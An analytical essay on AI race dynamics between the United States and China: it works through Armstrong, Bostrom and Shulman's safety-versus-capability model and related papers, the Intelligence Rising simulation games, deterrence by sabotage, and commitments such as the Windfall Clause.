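*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, which is how fast it could go without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance of avoiding a disaster that would ruin everyone. Unlike an arms race in Richardson's equations, this race ends as soon as one team wins.

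The remaining parameter is enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing. A team with an enmity of 0.4 considers a rival's victory 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. At 1 it considers the two equally bad, and at 0 it does not care who wins. If a safe victory is worth 1 and the winner's safety is *s*, the winner can expect a payoff of *s*, and a loser with enmity *e* can expect (1 − *e*)*s*.

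Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader wins as long as its safety exceeds its rival's by no more than D, counting a tie as a win for the leader. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival has two options:

1. It can cut its own safety to just below *s* − D and win, which is worth about *s* − D to it.
2. It can accept defeat, which is worth (1 − *e*)*s*.

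The rival will cut its safety if *s* − D > (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *es* > D. The leader can therefore keep its safety as high as D/*e* without giving the rival a reason to undercut it. If D is at least *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates the model and gives the same formula. Its formula for average risk provides a second check. If the capabilities of two teams are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum *μ*, the average gap between them is *μ*/3. Average safety should then be *μ*/(3*e*), provided *μ* is no larger than *e*, and the paper's formula gives this result. With *n* teams, average safety is *μ*/((*n* + 1)*e*). If *μ* equals *e*, the average chance of disaster is two thirds with two teams and five sixths with five. The risk is higher with five because the top two teams are usually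 closer together when more teams compete.

The numbers in the next table are invented for illustration.

| Lead (D) | Enmity (*e*) | Leader's safety | Rival's safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.04 |

If the lead grows from 0.3 to 0.4 and nothing else changes, safety rises from 0.50 to 0.67. But if enmity also rises from 0.6 to 0.9, safety falls to 0.44, because enmity has grown by half and the lead by only a third. A larger lead reduces safety only if enmity grows proportionally more than the lead.

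D/*e* is also the most safety the leader can keep, and the leader may have to accept less. If the rival cuts its safety to zero, even though it gains nothing by doing so, the leader can keep only D.

### Whose fear matters

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same enmity. If the two teams' enmities differ, the *e* in the formula is the rival's, because the rival's temptation to cut safety limits how careful the leader can be. The leader's fear of losing has no effect, since it wins anyway. A leader could therefore become much more afraid as its lead grew and still be able to take more precautions than before.

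In practice, the leader can only estimate how far the rival would go to win, and its fear can do harm if the estimate is wrong. Suppose the rival's enmity is 0.6 but an alarmed leader believes it is 0.9. With a lead of 0.4, the leader will choose a safety level of 0.44 when it could have kept 0.67. Threat inflation would reduce safety by a third.

The leader's own fear also matters if nobody knows who is ahead. Every team can then raise its chance of winning by cutting safety, and the more it minds losing, the more it will cut. This case is closer to the real competition, in which nobody can measure the lead exactly.

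Even so, a race can be safer when the teams know less about their capabilities. If neither of two teams knows either team's capability, the model gives a safety level of *μ*/2*e*. When *μ* equals *e*, that level is one half, compared with an average of one third when both teams know both capabilities. *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that information increases the risk. This happens because when two teams learn they are almost level, each tries to undercut the other on safety until hardly any remains.

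Overall, the model gives Aschenbrenner considerable support. Safety in the model falls to zero when no one has a lead, so a close race is the worst kind. Nothing in Pomeroy's experiments suggests that a leader's estimate of its rival's hostility grows in proportion to its lead. We cannot convert the effects he measured into the model's values for enmity, but they look too small to cancel the benefit of a substantially larger lead.

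The rival's actual enmity could rise much faster, depending on what the leader says it will do after winning. A Chinese official may not mind losing very much after reading that American companies want to cure diseases, but has reason to mind a great deal after reading about robust military superiority and an eternal 1991, since that was the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

In the model, D is the gap in capability before either team takes precautions, so a country cannot increase it by dropping precautions and instead needs more chips, money or talented researchers. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) criticises politicians and companies who want to remove safety rules to win. He argues that AI capabilities spread so fast that the extra speed gives an advantage of only months. If he is right, chip controls are at least the right kind of measure for Aschenbrenner's purpose, unlike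 deregulation.

### Reasons to keep going

The most important limitation of Armstrong and colleagues' model is its assumption that the leader gains nothing from winning by a wide margin. The modeled leader wants to win as safely as possible, so it automatically spends its whole lead on safety. The model therefore shows how much safety a leader could choose and still win, but not whether a real leader would choose it.

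*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to develop, from stopping completely to racing at full speed. The leader has a reason to keep going because each firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. Safety research advances at its own pace, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has gone beyond what that research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, the firms may settle into a self-sustaining pattern of either racing or keeping pace with safety research. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour restraint. But under the model's simplest assumption about how danger grows, racing remains possible even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

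In this model, firms that have time to be safe may still race, because each will race if it expects the other to.

Other models also have more than one possible outcome. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) analyses a game in which each side either always develops safely or never does. With the game's payoffs, both sides will be unsafe if unsafe development has less than about a 52 per cent chance of ending in disaster, and both will be safe if the chance is above about 92 per cent. In between, each side does best by matching the other, so both may be safe or both unsafe. The main finding is that the side that falls behind is the one that develops unsafely, which fits Armstrong and colleagues' result that the rival's temptation sets the limit.

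*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleakest conclusion, that players will race as though there were no danger if a disaster would hurt them all equally. Each player expects the same loss from disaster whether it waits or acts, so the loss doesn't affect its decision. This holds only if a player's choice doesn't change the chance of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the loss does affect the decision, because a winner who takes more care makes disaster less likely. A leader therefore has a reason to slow down if it believes its own caution makes a difference, but not if it believes somebody else will soon cause the disaster anyway.

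### Would a rival wait?

Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of the case for racing but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. If superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive strategic advantage, and governments know this, China would see an American project as a threat to its survival, especially if superintelligence could find and destroy China's nuclear weapons. China would then have good reason to attack American data centres or chip factories before the project finished.

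They consider three ways the United States might avoid this. China might not understand what was at stake, but then the United States would have no Chinese project to race against. The United States might keep its project secret, but that would be very hard because it would need enormous data centres, a lot of power and many researchers. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but that would require a close race, which would leave the United States no lead to spend on safety.

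Theft creates a similar problem. If Chinese spies can steal American models and research, the American lead will disappear, but if they cannot, China has more reason to use force. Katzke and Futerman probably overstate this dilemma, because the American lead in models has averaged about seven months, which is neither parity nor an overwhelming advantage. A lead of that size could give the United States time for some safety work without frightening China into war, but it is much smaller than the lead Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

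Their argument about losing control is stronger. AI that improved gradually would give other countries time to respond, so only a sudden jump could produce a decisive advantage. But a sudden jump would also make control hardest, because methods that worked on one generation of systems might fail on a much more capable one. A lead would therefore be most valuable in the scenario where each month of it improves safety the least. They add that even a well-controlled superintelligence would give a few people in the winning country enormous power over everyone else there.

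In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) also expect rivals to resist. They argue that each country can disable another's bid for dominance, a situation they compare to nuclear deterrence and call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A rival could begin by spying, then have insiders or hackers quietly spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could openly attack a data centre's power supply or cooling system and, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. Burying the data centre would make it take three to five times as long to build, and the rival could still sabotage it during construction.

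They add that many top AI researchers are Chinese, so an American crash programme might have to depend on citizens of the country it was meant to defeat.

Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would readily attack, because both have nuclear weapons and a government seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over computers that don't seem to be doing any harm. Many politicians also regard superintelligence as science fiction. Hendrycks and colleagues' main precedent for sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer program that damaged Iranian nuclear equipment, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Still, Rendall and colleagues think a government might take the risk if it saw clear signs that a rival's AI was rapidly improving itself, which is when Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to slow down and spend its lead on safety.

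### The triple risk

Rendall and colleagues mainly argue that an American race for superintelligence carries three risks. The United States could lose the race, it could provoke a war, or humans could lose control of the superintelligence. The first two risks are familiar from older arms races, but the third is different because the winner would suffer along with everyone else.

Rendall and colleagues also question what the United States would do with a lead. In their reading, Aschenbrenner assumed that it could intimidate China into accepting a safety regime, or disarm China and overthrow its government with acceptable losses. The United States could not get the Soviet Union to accept the Baruch Plan even when it alone had atomic weapons, and China today is much stronger than the Soviet Union was in 1946. Aschenbrenner also assumed that an American government would want a safety regime.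 They think the Trump administration has pursued dominance in AI while showing little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned.

This objection applies even if fear does not grow with power, because a calm president who thinks alignment is a minor problem will still spend a lead on something else. But it depends on who is in government, and a later president might care more about alignment.

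Before the first atomic test, scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable chance of this at three in a million, and the calculated risk was lower, so the test went ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues cite this example and fear that officials in an AI race might accept a chance of losing control above 10 per cent if the alternative were to fall behind. Compton's limit dates from after Germany's defeat, when nobody else was close to a bomb. This slightly supports Aschenbrenner, because it suggests that people who are far ahead can be very strict.

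### Forty-three simulated races

Nobody has yet won a race to superintelligence, so some researchers have simulated one. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of the role-playing game *Intelligence Rising* held between September 2020 and July 2024. Two teams played the American and Chinese governments, and two played technology companies. In each turn, each team secretly chose up to two policies and decided how to divide its research effort. A facilitator then worked out what happened. If a team built the most advanced kind of AI in the game, a dice roll helped determine whether it was safe.

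Countries and their companies repeatedly formed rival blocs, and the losing bloc often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI. Companies told governments they cared about safety but often gave it low priority in private. Teams that signed agreements to slow down sometimes kept working in secret. Negotiations that began near the end of the game usually failed.

In a pattern that bears directly on Aschenbrenner's plan, American companies tended to get ahead of Chinese ones when both governments mostly stayed out of the way. But the American companies often neglected safety and sometimes provoked a violent Chinese response. Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that a violent response was more likely when two American companies were racing each other. The United States then had a lead, but neither company thought it could use that lead for safety.

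The evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of games. The same three people helped design the game, ran all 43 sessions and wrote up the results from memory, having filled in a record form for only 17 sessions. They also had to judge the outcomes of players' freely chosen actions during play, so a facilitator who expected races to end in war could have steered a session that way, a problem they acknowledge. Most players were already interested in AI risk, and five sessions took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on AI risk. The designers also built competition into the rules, so the game cannot show how likely a race is.

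They also did not compare sessions with large and small leads. In many games several teams reached the most advanced AI in the same turn, so there were few chances to see what a team with a long lead would do. Facilitators could test Aschenbrenner's plan fairly easily by assigning teams leads of different lengths and recording how much research effort each team put into safety.

Katzke and Futerman cite these games as evidence that the losing side would attack, so the two works are not independent support for that prediction.

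### A less careful winner

Supporters of seeking a lead can reply that American restraint might let someone worse win. Katzke and Futerman themselves give an example. Suppose American officials think there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the superintelligence they are about to build. They also think that if they stop, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which they consider just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will then accept the 10 per cent risk and go ahead.

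The reply is serious, but it depends heavily on the estimates. If the chance of losing control were 25 per cent, the same officials should stop. Both figures would be guesses, and a government that exaggerated the threat from China would overestimate the second. If power inflated a leader's perception of threats, it could lead to recklessness in this way too.

Aschenbrenner's supporters can also point to Chinese researchers who consider catastrophic risks remote. A rival that does not believe in the danger will cut safety more readily than the model assumes, because it thinks the cuts are harmless. But someone in Beijing could say the same about the US government, with some justification if Rendall and colleagues are right about the Trump administration.

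The two camps disagree mainly over what each country would gain by racing alone. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) say that supporters of racing see it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, and they reject this description. Katzke and Futerman prefer to describe it as a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, a country's payoff is 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only its rival races.

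Under these payoffs, a country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p* can expect 10*p* from restraint and 1 + *p* from racing. It should hold back if *p* is more than one ninth, so even weak verification would be enough. But the result is very sensitive to the payoff from racing while the rival holds back. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, *p* would have to be above one half. If it were 12, racing would always be better and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma.

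No one can observe these payoffs. A government that is confident it can control superintelligence will place a high value on racing alone, and a leading country's government may well be more confident than others. If its officials also become more willing to take risks, as Pomeroy's American participants did, a growing lead could make them see a prisoner's dilemma where they once saw a trust dilemma.

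### Getting a leader to spend its lead

A leader that wants to be careful may still find reasons to delay, so it helps to make commitments before anyone is far ahead. Bova and colleagues studied one such commitment, the Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues first proposed in 2020. Companies would promise to donate a large share of any enormous profits from AI to good causes. Some of this money would benefit the losers, so they would mind losing less, and enmity would fall.

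The clause multiplies enmity by (1 − *τ*)/(1 − *τd*), where *τ* is the share of profits pledged and *d* measures how little the companies value the donations, on the same scale as enmity. If companies pledge half their profits and *d* is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, which would reduce enmity from 0.6 to 1/3. A company with a lead of 0.3 could then raise its safety from 0.50 to 0.90.

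Bova and colleagues found that companies would often gain by signing the clause before they knew who was ahead, and would rarely want to withdraw after finding out. The clause would take effect only if every competitor signed, so no company would risk being the only one bound by it. Enforcing it would be harder. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with transformative AI might become powerful enough to obstruct the courts. Enforcement would be harder still between countries, which have no common court.

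A government could make a simpler commitment by saying in advance how it would use a lead. For example, it could promise to pause for three months to test its AI if it were at least six months ahead when that AI began to automate most AI research. Unlike Jake Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, such a rule would prevent officials from redefining what counts as a healthy lead each time they achieved one. But a later government could abandon the rule, and probably would if it were frightened.

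Outside verification could make such promises more believable. The evaluators Amodei wants inside companies could check whether a company that claims to be spending time on safety is doing so. The information result in Armstrong and colleagues' model is a reason for evaluators to be careful about what they publish. Safety reports could reassure a rival, but precise capability figures might reveal that the race is closer than anyone thought.

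Inspectors verifying an international agreement need to see enough to detect cheating but not so much that they learn military secrets, a problem Katzke and Futerman take from the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman. Katzke and Futerman think this is manageable for superintelligence, because a project would need huge data centres that are easy to spot and distinct from most civilian AI. That distinction looks doubtful because companies also build their most capable commercial models in huge data centres. An inspector might struggle to tell a forbidden project from an ordinary product. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually allow people to build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

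Limiting the leader's aims might do more. In the illustrative table, a country with a lead of 0.4 facing an enmity of 0.9 can reach a safety level of 0.44. It could raise that to 0.67 by increasing its lead from 0.4 to 0.6 or by reducing its rival's enmity from 0.9 to 0.6. Increasing the lead may take years and alarm the rival, which would raise its enmity. After running their games, Gruetzemacher and colleagues came to believe that an agreement guaranteeing the independence of both democratic and non-democratic governments was critical to a good outcome. They became more willing to accept a Chinese victory under such an agreement. Aschenbrenner would find that hard to accept, since he feared that superintelligence would let dictatorships last forever.

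The leader could also share methods that reduce the speed every team has to give up for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country wants its rivals to lose control of superintelligence, and that during the Cold War the United States shared with the Soviet Union information about devices that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. If new methods halved the speed a team had to give up for a given level of safety, the formula would become 2D/*e*. A lead of 0.3 against an enmity of 0.6 would then be enough for complete safety. But sharing could help a rival catch up if the same methods also make AI more useful. For example, research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also helps to sell it.
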